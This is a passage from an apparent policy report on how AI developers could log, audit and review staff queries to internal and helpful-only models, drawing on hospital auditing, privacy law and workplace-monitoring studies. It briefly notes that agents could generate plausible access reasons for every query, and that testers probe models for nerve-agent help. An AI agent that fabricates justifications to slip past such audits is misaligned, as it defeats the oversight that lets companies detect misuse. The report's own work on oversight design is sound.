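Developers could adopt the practice of asking staff to state a reason for access, but the results from Buenos Aires suggest that they shouldn't ask too often. A researcher who has to justify every query will soon type anything. Agents would make this worse, because an agent could write a plausible reason for each of its thousand queries without the researcher thinking about it. It would be better to ask the researcher once, at the start of a project, and have someone check the answer.

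Explanation-based auditing would need a substitute for the relationship between patient and clinician. A developer could look for a path from the subject of a query to the work of the person who sent it:

| What explains an access at a hospital | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The patient has an appointment with the doctor | The employee has an assigned test on the subject |
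| The doctor ordered an X-ray from the radiologist | Another team asked the employee for help |
| The nurse works with the patient's doctor | The employee belongs to the project's team |
| Staff stated a reason in an emergency | A manager gave temporary access during a security incident |

In the router example, no path would connect a speech recognition engineer with a request to break into a router, so the query would go to a reviewer. If a tester made the same request, an assignment on network attacks would explain it.

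A similar system for staff queries to AI models would be harder to build than the hospital version. Hospitals record appointments and X-ray orders because they could not run without them, but an AI developer might have no reliable list of who is testing what. If it required one, some staff would register projects as vague as "general safety research", which could explain almost any query. The software would also have to work out what each query was about, whereas every hospital record belongs to a named patient.

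An employee can misuse a record even when there is an explanation for opening it. For example, a doctor who has an appointment with a patient can still sell the patient's details. An AI developer should therefore review some of the staff queries that have an explanation too, especially those of testers who work on dangerous subjects.

Patients can help detect misuse of their records. Fawcett and the Finnish nurse both suspected a problem before their hospitals did, because somebody knew things about them that they had told almost no one. The biggest loss in applying this kind of auditing to AI model queries is that nobody is in the patient's position, so the developer has to do all the searching for misuse itself.

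Showing employees the queries logged under their own names could recover a small part of this protection. An employee who saw an unfamiliar conversation might discover that another person, or an unattended agent, was using their login. This would make attribution more reliable at little cost, though it would not catch people who misuse their own accounts.

A warning email might also work for staff who use a less-restricted model for unapproved but fairly harmless purposes. The hospital trial's wording is a good example to follow because it allowed for a purpose the hospital did not know about. An email would not be enough for a question about nerve agents, which needs a person's immediate attention.

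## Who may read the records, and what privacy law allows

A company that logs its staff's queries also has to decide who may read the log, because anyone who reads another employee's queries may learn a great deal from them. Privacy law limits that decision, much more in Europe than in the United States.

### What the log contains

A log of full prompts and answers is among the most sensitive things an AI developer owns. Researchers paste in code and unpublished results, so someone who stole a year's log could follow the company's research almost day by day. If a tester spends a month checking whether a helpful-only model can explain how to make a nerve agent, and it can, the log will also contain those explanations.

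Staff also ask models for personal help, such as with reading a medical result, deciding whether to leave a job or wording a complaint. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised concerns internally about OpenAI's security even before it launched ChatGPT in 2022. An employee who used an internal model to draft such a warning would leave a copy that the criticised managers might find.

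Agents add text to their prompts that the user did not type. An agent searching an employee's inbox for an invoice, for example, may copy in other people's messages, and the log then holds private details about people who never used the model.

### What each control costs

A company can restrict access to the log in several ways, and most of them make misuse a little harder to find.

| Control | What it helps prevent | What it costs in detection |
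|---|---|---|
| Only a few named security staff can read the text | Casual browsing | Fewer readers who would recognise an odd request in a specialist field |
| Readers must give a reason for each search | Searches out of curiosity or spite | Less chance of finding a pattern that nobody was looking for |
| A second person approves each search | Abuse by a single reader | Delay, which matters if an attack is under way |
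| The company logs every search of the log | Secret searches | Very little, though some analysts may hesitate to look |
| Line managers have no access | Use of queries in performance reviews | The person who best knows the employee's work never sees the query |
| The company deletes text quickly | Large thefts of old text | Slow misuse disappears before anyone investigates |
| Software shows people only what it flags | Reading of innocent queries | People cannot notice what the software missed |

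Some of these drawbacks are easy to reduce. An analyst can ask a manager whether an employee is assigned to test network attacks, without showing the manager the query. In an emergency, the analyst could open a record alone and have a second person check the search the next morning, much as hospitals review access after a doctor overrides the normal limits.

A stated reason is more useful if it also limits the search. In the router example, eleven people share the account "eval-runner", and at least ten of them presumably did nothing wrong. An analyst investigating the break-in needs that account's queries about routers from around the relevant date, but not everything the team asked that year.

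Showing reviewers only flagged queries is the hardest control to get right. Suppose an employee asks fifty nearly innocent questions, and the software has an independent 2 per cent chance of flagging each one. It will flag at least one about 64 per cent of the time, but a reviewer who sees that question without the other forty-nine will probably close the alert. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to request the employee's related queries, with a second person's approval.

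### Who checks administrators and executives

Log administrators can often read everything, because they run the storage. Tamper-evident storage can expose an administrator who changes a record, but it does not prevent or detect reading. A company can encrypt the text and give the keys to a different team, so reading it requires someone from each team. It can also send the record of log searches to a system the administrators do not run.

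Somebody then has to check the people who check the log. Each layer of checking is much smaller than the one before, though the layers could go on forever. A company with millions of queries a week might search the log only 40 times a week, or about 2,000 times a year, so one person outside the security team could read the stated reason for every search.

Executives are harder to oversee because they can dismiss most of the people who might review their queries. Many large companies deal with this partly through internal audit, a team that tests whether the company's controls work and reports to the board rather than to management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that such a team could give an AI developer's board a more accurate picture of risk and receive reports from whistleblowers, but warns that senior management can compromise the team's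 independence.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say that auditors need technical evidence, including the logs themselves, to find out whether the log is complete and the access limits work. Reading policies can confirm only that a company has a rule about logging. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting only specialist auditors see the most sensitive material, in a "clean room" with no outside network connection and no way to copy data out. The company would also log what the auditors did there.

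Their paper includes an invented audit finding that applies well to staff queries. In it, a company's standard retention rule has deleted key conversations before investigators could use them, and the auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. This would preserve some evidence without keeping everyone's text, but it would not help with conversations nobody had flagged.

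Internal auditors already work inside the company's security perimeter, but outsiders may not trust the company to audit itself. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The company could send alerts about executives' queries to the head of audit and an independent director at the same time, and let no executive close them. This would still depend on a board willing to act against the chief executive, which is less likely if a founder controls the board.

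Anthropic has part of such a structure. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and they have a choice of recipients. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, and about once a year the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. Because central logging is a public goal rather than a commitment, a reviewer could finish the review without testing whether executives' queries reach the log.

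Outside auditors are harder for an executive to intimidate, but they see only what their contract lets them see. In September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Koch and two co-authors, who write as advocates for AI whistleblowers, object in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that under voluntary arrangements a company shares what it likes and hides the rest. Their objection applies to logs, since a company could leave its executives' queries out of the auditor's contract.

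European data protection regulators already have the power to inspect personal data that a company holds about its staff, so they may have a clearer right to examine a developer's query log than most AI regulators do. But they would mainly check whether the company reads too much of the log, and would be unlikely to object if it read too little.

### European privacy law

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic employ people in London and Dublin. For staff in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any query log that can be linked to a person. The United Kingdom kept most of these rules after leaving the EU.

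The GDPR allows logging, but the employer needs a legal basis for it. Consent is usually a poor basis because an employee can hardly refuse an employer freely. Most companies would rely instead on "legitimate interests", which means showing that monitoring is necessary for a proper purpose and that this purpose outweighs the effect on staff. The company must tell staff what it collects, collect no more than it needs, and delete the data when the need ends. It generally cannot reuse the data for an incompatible purpose, so a log meant to detect help with weapons should not be used in performance reviews. Stricter rules apply to details such as health and union membership, which staff may include in their queries without being asked.

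The leading European case on monitoring employees' messages is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). The court is separate from the EU, and its rulings also bind the UK. A company had asked a sales engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account for talking to clients, and in July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied using the account privately, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his brother and his fiancée, and then dismissed him.

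The Romanian courts upheld the employee's dismissal because the company had banned personal use of its computers. The European Court ruled by eleven votes to six that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. The Council of Europe's *Monitoring an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* explains that they had not established whether he was told in advance that the company might monitor his messages, or considered how far the monitoring intruded. The ban on private use was therefore not enough to justify reading whatever he wrote.

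The Court listed six matters that national judges should examine. It distinguished between monitoring the flow of messages and reading their content. Strasbourg Observers (2017) includes this distinction among the measures of how intrusive monitoring is. For staff queries, the flow would be who used which model and when. Reading the content needs a stronger justification.

### Applying the tests to full prompt logging

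Suppose a developer with 300 staff in Dublin stores every prompt and answer for two years under the employee's name. Its handbook says the company "may monitor its systems", and every manager can search their own team's queries. The table applies the Court's six tests to this plan and to a more careful one.

| Test | The original plan | A plan more likely to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff have clear notice beforehand? | One vague sentence | A notice, before logging starts, that the company stores full text and that people may read it |
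| How intrusive is the monitoring? | Two years of text, open to every manager | Text kept for 90 days on ordinary tools and a year on helpful-only models, with six trained readers |
| Does the employer have good reasons? | "Security" | A written account of the harms, such as help with weapons and theft of research |
| Would something less intrusive work? | Nobody considered it | Software checks first, and people read only what it flags or a second person approves |
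| What happens to the employee as a result? | Managers can use anything they find | Only misuse investigations may use the text, and the employee can answer before any punishment |
| Are there safeguards against abuse? | None | The company logs every search, and staff can complain to somebody outside the security team |

The original plan would probably fail, perhaps for lack of proper notice alone. The second plan would have a good chance of passing for helpful-only models. Records of query traffic without content would show that an employee sent forty queries in a week but not that they were about nerve agents, so it is hard to see how a less intrusive method could serve the same purpose.

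The developer has less reason to store the text of queries to an ordinary coding assistant that refuses dangerous requests. It could delete the text sooner than the times and account names. It could also let staff ask some personal questions on a separate tool with the public model's safeguards, which would keep many medical questions out of the log.

No European court seems to have ruled yet on staff prompts to an AI model. A company might argue that a prompt is not correspondence, since no other person receives it. That defence would be risky, because the article of the European Convention on Human Rights that protects correspondence also protects private life. The GDPR applies whether or not a prompt counts as correspondence.

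National labour law can add another step. In Germany, if staff have elected a works council, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. A developer with a works council in its Munich office would have to negotiate before turning on its review software there. This might leave the office unmonitored for months, but staff would hear about the monitoring from representatives they elected.

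The UK data protection regulator's October 2023 guidance is similar to the Court's tests. It tells employers to define their purpose, use the least intrusive method that achieves it, and inform workers. Employers must assess the risks in writing before starting monitoring that is likely to create a high risk for workers. The regulator accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime, so a developer would have some room to investigate one employee without warning them.

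### Finding out who looked

Staff may also want to know whether anyone has read their queries. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar request in *Pankki S* (2023). A man who was an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times. He asked for their names in May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him. According to SCL's *CJEU says individuals have the right to know* (2023), the bank refused because the names were its employees' personal data.

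The court ruled that he had a right to know when his colleagues looked at his data and for what purpose, but generally not who they were. A person can get the names only if they are essential for exercising their rights, and the court must also weigh the rights of the employees who looked. This assumes the employees were following the bank's instructions. The Belgian law firm Claeys & Engels describes a later case in which three people suspected that somebody at a public authority had looked them up for private reasons, up to 15 times. Belgium's data protection authority found no automatic right to the name, but held that one must check whether the employee had acted under the employer's authority.

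If the same reasoning covers query logs, an engineer in Dublin could ask the developer when and why reviewers had opened the engineer's conversations. The developer could answer only if it had recorded the date and purpose of each search. It might be able to delay its answer during an active investigation, since the GDPR lets national laws restrict the right of access for purposes such as preventing crime. Keeping reviewers' names private also helps detection, because a reviewer may be more willing to question a powerful colleague's queries if that colleague cannot find out who raised the concern.

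### The law in the United States

American employers have much more freedom. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bans intercepting messages or opening stored ones without authority, but it makes exceptions for consent and for the company that provides the service. A developer that runs its own model and warns staff that it keeps their prompts should have little difficulty under this law. Opening an employee's personal account with another company's chatbot would be much riskier legally.

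Some states require employers to give notice of monitoring. Since May 2022, New York employers that monitor electronic communications have had to tell new employees in writing and get their acknowledgement. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. These laws do not require the employer to have a good reason or to limit what it reads, so the first Dublin plan might need only a better notice to be legal in New York. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, employees of larger companies have also been able since 2023 to ask what personal information their employer holds about them.

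Labour law limits how employers may monitor staff queries. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even without a union, and employers may not spy on that activity. If an engineer asks an internal model to help with a letter to colleagues about pay, software that flags the letter as "hostile to management" could put the company in breach. The Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so it doesn't protect some of the vendors' workers who rate models' answers.

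### Courts and investigators

A company that promises staff a short retention period may be unable to keep the promise if a court orders it to preserve the logs. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November, the judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with users' names removed, and a higher judge upheld the order in January 2026. Those logs came from customers, but a court can treat staff logs the same way if they are relevant to a case.

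Regulators can also ask for records. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). There is no public indication of whether these demands cover staff queries.

Staff queries have appeared in one criminal case. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports that the FBI's affidavit quotes questions the engineer allegedly asked an internal OpenAI productivity agent, such as where the company usually met external partners. The engineer's lawyer has said the allegations seem out of character. Nothing suggests that the agent was a less-restricted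 model.

Each of these questions would look innocent on its own, since people ask about meeting rooms every day. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether anything had alerted it to the prompts before staff found the recorder. The queries apparently helped explain events afterwards.

The questions ran from 17 August to 16 September, and staff found the recorder on 30 September. If logs had been kept for only 30 days, they would by then have gone back only to 31 August, and the first two weeks of questions would have been lost.

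It is less certain who wrote another set of prompts, about building and encrypting a recorder. They came from a chatbot account linked to the engineer's wife, whom prosecutors have not charged. Bot Mutiny reports that this account shared several identifiers with the engineer's own. The shared identifiers are evidence that the accounts are linked, but they do not by themselves establish who typed the prompts, because two people in one household may share a device and an internet connection.

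### Leakers and whistleblowers

The same records that helped investigators in that case could help a company find out who talked to a journalist. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI's security team is said to do this by giving the text of a news article to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model then reportedly suggests which files or channels contained the information and who had access to them. The report relies on one anonymous source, does not mention prompt logs, and leaves it unclear whether the method has ever identified anybody.

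Companies have legitimate reasons to look for leaks, such as catching an employee who passes secret algorithms to a competitor. But software that compares articles with internal text will also identify whistleblowers, along with everyone else who had access to the information, most of whom will have told nobody.

A record of access can be ambiguous, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows. One of them, Jasmine Wang, said the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting work and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she opened the message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. A log could show that she opened the email, and perhaps when she reported it, but not whether she opened it by mistake. OpenAI alleges a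 wider pattern of misconduct and denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. No public account mentions OpenAI using the researchers' prompts, and no developer is publicly known to have identified a whistleblower from staff queries to a model.

Several laws would restrict what a company could do after such a search. California protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government or to a manager, and SB 53 adds protection for some employees who work on the most serious AI risks. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers reports about breaches of the AI Act, requires companies to keep a reporter's identity confidential, and extends to contractors' workers. Anthropic also promises to protect people who report breaches of its safety policy from retaliation. Most of these protections forbid punishing the reporter, so they are less useful to an employee whose manager has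 quietly read their drafts and given them less interesting work.

A company could reduce this risk by requiring approval from the head of audit or an independent director before anyone searches staff queries for the source of a leak. This would slow the search for real thieves, so the approver would need to be available at short notice.

If an employee asks an internal model to improve the wording of an anonymous report, the log will show their name beside the text. The company should warn staff about this and exclude the text of reports from its log searches. The reporting form can be an ordinary web page with no company login, because without a model behind it, nobody can use it to get help with a weapon.

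## Whether monitoring deters misuse or inhibits research

Employees may change what they ask a model if they know somebody might read their queries. This helps if it stops an employee from planning an attack, but does harm if it stops a safety researcher from finding out whether the model would assist with one.

### Why safety researchers may hold back

Safety researchers trigger many of the alerts because their job includes making prohibited requests. The Next Web reports that 757 of the transcripts Anthropic flagged for harmful biology came from its own teams. After a year, a tester may have sent thousands of requests that would look damning in a disciplinary hearing.

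If a reviewer misunderstands a test, only the tester suffers, while the benefit of running one more test goes mostly to the company and the public. Suppose a tester assigned to chemical weapons notices that a helpful-only model gives oddly detailed answers about the company's own security. Following this up would mean asking dozens of unassigned questions about how to defeat that security. The tester would gain at most an interesting result, but could lose a career if a reviewer misread the questions. Many people would drop the idea. Safety testing may be most valuable when it follows unexpected leads like this one, so the loss could be serious even if the total number of tests hardly fell.

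Some researchers might pursue an idea on a tool that the company does not log, such as a downloadable model on a personal computer. The company would then know less than it did before monitoring began, and the results might not apply to its own model. Other researchers might leave for an employer that monitors them less. The company would struggle to notice any of this, because its log would not include the tests that people decided not to run on its systems.

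AI researchers have made a similar complaint about how developers treat outsiders. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that usage policies generally prohibit prompts meant to elicit harmful output, so a tester who writes them may lose an account or face a lawsuit. Its authors report that legal uncertainty and technical barriers have affected them personally. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a related open letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

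This evidence is anecdotal, and someone can sign a proposal they agree with without ever having abandoned a test. Employees are also in a different position. Their employer has usually asked them to write harmful prompts, so they are less likely to get into trouble for it, but they would lose more if they did. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made others more nervous, although no public account of that case mentions the researchers' prompts. Studies of other monitored people give a better idea of how large the effect might be.

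### Theft in restaurants

Some of the best evidence that monitoring deters misconduct comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that adopted software for detecting theft by staff. Because the restaurants started using it at different times, the researchers could compare the change at a restaurant that had just adopted it with the change over the same period at restaurants that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affects all the restaurants equally, such as a busy holiday season.

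After restaurants began using IT to monitor staff, theft fell and revenue rose by about 7 per cent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*. The improvement seemed to come mainly from staff changing their behaviour, and much less from restaurants replacing dishonest staff. Pierce and colleagues conclude that misconduct depends on how managers run a business as well as on the ethics of the people they hire.

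The software counts only the theft it detects, and some servers may have switched to methods it missed. But if most of them had, revenue would probably not have risen. A more serious weakness is that the firms chose when to adopt the software. If managers tightened other rules at the same time, the study's estimate of the software's effect would include the effects of those rules too.

*Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment with 768 call-centre employees in which cheating increased when monitoring seemed weaker. Becker's formula predicts this, but the researchers think the formula fits only some employees. Others refrain from cheating out of goodwill towards their employer, which strict monitoring may erode. The hospital trial of warning emails also supports deterrence, but only among people the hospital had already caught.

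### Monitored people who behave worse

Other studies have linked monitoring to more misconduct. Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and deliberately work slowly. EQ Consultants' *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules* (2022) reproduces their summary. The survey cannot show that monitoring caused the misconduct, since employers may monitor more closely where people already misbehave.

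Thiel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half that they would be electronically monitored while they worked, then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those who expected monitoring were more likely to cheat than those who didn't. They were also more likely to hold the person in charge of the monitoring responsible for their behaviour, which Thiel and colleagues think weakened the participants' own sense of right and wrong. The effect was smaller when the experimenters treated participants respectfully and paid them the promised reward.

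The summary gives no figure for the difference in cheating. Participants in a short online task also have little to lose, whereas an employee who could be fired or imprisoned has stronger reasons to behave, even without feeling responsible.

*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment in which researchers hired people for a short job and monitored the quality of their work, but not their punctuality or whether they stole. Monitoring improved quality only when combined with harsh incentives, and it made people substantially less punctual whatever the incentives. It had no effect on theft, which about 10 per cent of participants committed. The researchers think workers retaliated because they felt distrusted. If an AI developer reviewed queries resentfully and clumsily, its staff might similarly become less willing to report a colleague or admit a mistake, neither of which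 appears in a query log.

Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, found that messages about an organisation's values reduced misconduct among online workers, but that most of this effect disappeared when workers also learned that the organisation was monitoring them.

The effects of electronic monitoring are small when averaged over many workplaces. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* and measured each relationship with a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated.

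| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time or resources | 0.09 |

Monitoring accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in counterproductive behaviour between employees (the square of the correlation). Siegel and colleagues predicted that monitoring would improve performance but found no evidence that it did. They think laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects of monitoring in real workplaces.

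An average can hide differences between good and bad monitoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers had more positive attitudes when organisations monitored them openly and less invasively. The later published version, which covered 94 samples, also found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance and 0.11 with stress, and that the link with stress did not depend on how the organisation monitored. So more open and less invasive monitoring may reduce staff resentment without reducing stress.

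### Behind the factory curtain

None of these averages measures experimentation, which is what the objection is mainly about. The best evidence on that comes from *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), a study of a 14,000-worker mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see across the whole floor. Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the assembly lines for the study, and only three managers at the factory knew who they were. The students found that workers hid useful improvements from managers because anyone caught departing from the official method would be blamed for whatever had gone wrong.

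Bernstein had planned an experiment with more transparency. Then a worker told one of the embedded students that people would be much more productive if the factory hung curtains around the whole line, and Bernstein tested that instead. The factory put curtains around two randomly chosen lines for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so Bernstein compared four groups of workers behind curtains with 28 others.

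| Average number of defect-free devices per hour | Before the curtains | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that got curtains | 216 | 240 |
| Other lines | 219 | 218 |

Output behind the curtains rose by about 11 per cent. Workers' awareness of being studied is unlikely to explain the gain, since the night shift believed that the curtains were for something the day shift was doing and improved even more. Workers attributed the gain about equally to being able to fix temporary problems without waiting for permission, try out ideas before explaining them to managers, and avoid interruptions. Before the experiment, they had often waited for an expert when something went wrong. Behind the curtains, many taught themselves their neighbours' jobs and moved to wherever work was piling up.

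The size of the gain is uncertain because only two lines had curtains. Bernstein's most cautious estimate is 21 devices an hour, with an error range of about 2 to 40.

The curtain blocked the managers' view, but the factory's computers still counted every line's output each hour. The experiment is therefore evidence against letting managers watch how people work, not against keeping records. A log of prompts falls between the two. It records a researcher's work in great detail, including false starts, but nobody watches the researcher work and most entries are never read. The curtain also made it easier for teammates to see each other's improvisations. If research staff are similar, they may mind review by knowledgeable colleagues less than review by their managers.

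### Searches that people stopped making

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Researchers could then compare what people looked up before and after learning that a government might be watching.

Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The data cover 32 months and more than 81 million views. Together, the articles averaged 2.78 million views a month before the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of about 19 per cent.

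Whether Penney's model shows a lasting effect depends on whether it includes the article on Hamas, whose views jumped during two wars in Gaza, in November 2012 and July 2014. With the article included, the model shows an immediate fall of about a third and no significant change in the trend. Without it, the immediate fall is just under 25 per cent, and growth of about 41,000 views a month turns into a decline of about 26,000 a month. The model may also overstate the fall, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably made people more curious about terrorism shortly before the disclosures.

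Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid these subjects if they knew the government was monitoring people online. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint. Most people apparently did not expect to change their behaviour much, though a minority could still change it a lot.

Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015) looked at Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries during 2013. Almost 6,000 raters judged how likely each term was to get someone into trouble. After the Snowden disclosures, searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10 per cent. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might embarrass them in front of a friend.

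Surveys give similar results. In a Pew Research Center survey, 11 per cent of respondents said they had avoided search terms they thought might attract scrutiny. In another, by the writers' organisation PEN, 28 per cent of the members who responded said they had censored themselves, though writers who cared about the subject were presumably more likely to respond.

There is less evidence that people moved to more private tools. Marthews and Tucker note that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, still had only 0.4 per cent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. The number of people using Tor, which hides a user's location, seemed to rise fivefold that summer before falling back, but a network of infected computers caused much of the jump. If research staff behave similarly, more of them will skip a question than ask it elsewhere. A developer should still worry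 about the few who switch tools, since they may include the people with most to hide.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what was monitored. The restaurant software monitored staff for theft and discouraged it. Staff knew theft was wrong and could stop without doing their jobs any worse. The factory's managers watched everything, which discouraged useful departures from the rules. Reviewing queries to an AI model can discourage both misuse and useful work, because a request for help with a nerve agent may come from an attacker or from someone whose job is to prevent an attack.

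People's reactions to monitoring also depend on its purpose. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments that compared monitoring by software with monitoring by people. In two of them, participants had to come up with ideas, and those monitored by software did worse and complained more. In the largest, participants who imagined working in a call centre felt they had more freedom if the software was meant to help them improve than if it was meant to judge them. A developer can't honestly present a search for malicious insiders as coaching, but it can promise to keep the results out of performance reviews.

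Perceived fairness made a difference in Thiel and colleagues' experiment, and the call-centre researchers think goodwill towards an employer restrains many people. Fairness may matter less to someone who has already decided to cause harm, so an unfair system could alienate the honest majority without deterring any more misuse.

Marthews and Tucker point out that they measured the effect of surveillance becoming widely known, not of surveillance itself. So the knowledge that deters an attacker can also inhibit a researcher. Secret logging would avoid this only until staff found out, and it would often be illegal in Europe. A company has more control over how precise its notice to staff is. If staff know only that the company looks for "concerning use", a cautious researcher will avoid anything that might concern somebody. If the notice lists the forbidden purposes and gives examples of permitted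 tests, the researcher has much less to guess about. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70 per cent, though people can accept monitoring and still censor themselves.

### How far the comparison with research staff holds

How restaurant servers respond to monitoring is a poor guide to how well it would deter a serious attacker. Servers who steal take small amounts for financial gain, so a modest risk of dismissal may be enough to stop them. Their response may be a better guide to casual misuse, such as an employee using a helpful-only model for a private project that the company forbids.

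The factory study probably understates how much researchers benefit from freedom to experiment. A worker who assembles the same device 2,400 times a shift can improve the process only slightly, while a researcher's main task is to find something new. But factory workers could see their managers watching and knew that someone would come over within minutes if they made a mistake. A researcher who knows that people read only a tiny share of the log may soon forget about the monitoring, which would reduce both the harm to research and the deterrence of misuse.

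Assigned safety tests should survive monitoring fairly well, because a tester who stops asking about nerve agents will miss a deadline and a manager will ask why. The questions at risk are the optional ones, which nobody would miss. With these, researchers resemble web users, who have no duty to look anything up and can read something else if they feel uneasy about reading an article on dirty bombs.

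Suppose a developer's testers try 1,000 ideas a month, of which 900 are assigned and 100 are their own. If monitoring deters them from trying a fifth of their own ideas but doesn't affect the assigned ones, the total falls by only 2 per cent. A manager looking only at the total would miss this loss and conclude that monitoring was harmless. The one-fifth figure is a guess, though it is close to the fall in Wikipedia views.

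Siegel and colleagues point out that field studies of workplace monitoring have also concentrated on call centres, where the work is highly standardised. This is another reason not to apply their average to a research laboratory. On balance, the evidence makes some self-censorship among safety researchers likely, but it is not enough to estimate reliably how much.

### Registering a project in advance

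The most practical answer to the objection that monitoring inhibits research is to let researchers register risky work before they start. A registration could name the people, models, subject and dates. When software flagged a query, the reviewer would see the registration beside it and could usually close the alert without contacting anyone. Researchers would also have written proof that they had declared the work.

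The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a comparable bargain for outside researchers. Companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. In return, researchers would accept rules such as protecting privacy and avoiding harm to users. People who look for flaws in ordinary software already have similar protections, including voluntary commitments by companies and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. These protections show that such a bargain can work in practice, but not whether it leads people to test more.

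Registration could inhibit research if researchers had to wait for permission. The blog version of the proposal, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, says that outside researchers must often choose between waiting for unresponsive access programmes and breaking the rules. A developer could avoid this by making most registrations take effect when filed and requiring approval only for the most dangerous subjects. It could also accept registrations up to two days after the queries. The tester who noticed odd answers about security could then follow the lead immediately and explain it the next morning.

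Reviewers would still need to read some registered queries, since a dishonest tester could register a project as cover.

### Reviewing only what software flags

Developers already use software to limit how many transcripts people read. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, for example, included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic was looking for misconduct by models, so the search shows that the method works at scale but not how staff would feel if it were used to look for their own misconduct.

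Under flagged-only review, no person will ever read the queries of most employees. Safety researchers get the least protection, because software will flag much of what they write. It is also unclear whether people find software less intimidating than human reviewers. Schlund and Zitek's participants reacted worse to software than to human observers, and people changed their searches in 2013 although no official was likely to read any particular one. Flagged-only review therefore protects privacy well, but it protects research freedom only weakly unless the company combines it with registration.

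### A right to explain

A company could promise to ask for an explanation before it disciplines anyone over a query. It could still suspend access in the meantime, as long as the suspension did not count as punishment. The explanation should go into the record beside the alert, so that a later reviewer does not raise the same suspicion. If the company accepts the explanation, nothing should go into the employee's personnel file.

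The right to explain flagged queries would not be enough without registration. If software flagged 100 of a tester's queries in a week and each explanation took three minutes, the tester would spend five hours explaining them. A single registration could account for most of those alerts in advance, so the tester would only need to explain the unusual ones.

Thiel and colleagues' finding about fairness gives this idea some indirect support. Their experiment varied how politely the experimenters behaved and whether they paid what they had promised, but it did not test the effect of letting people respond to an accusation.

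### Researchers on the review body

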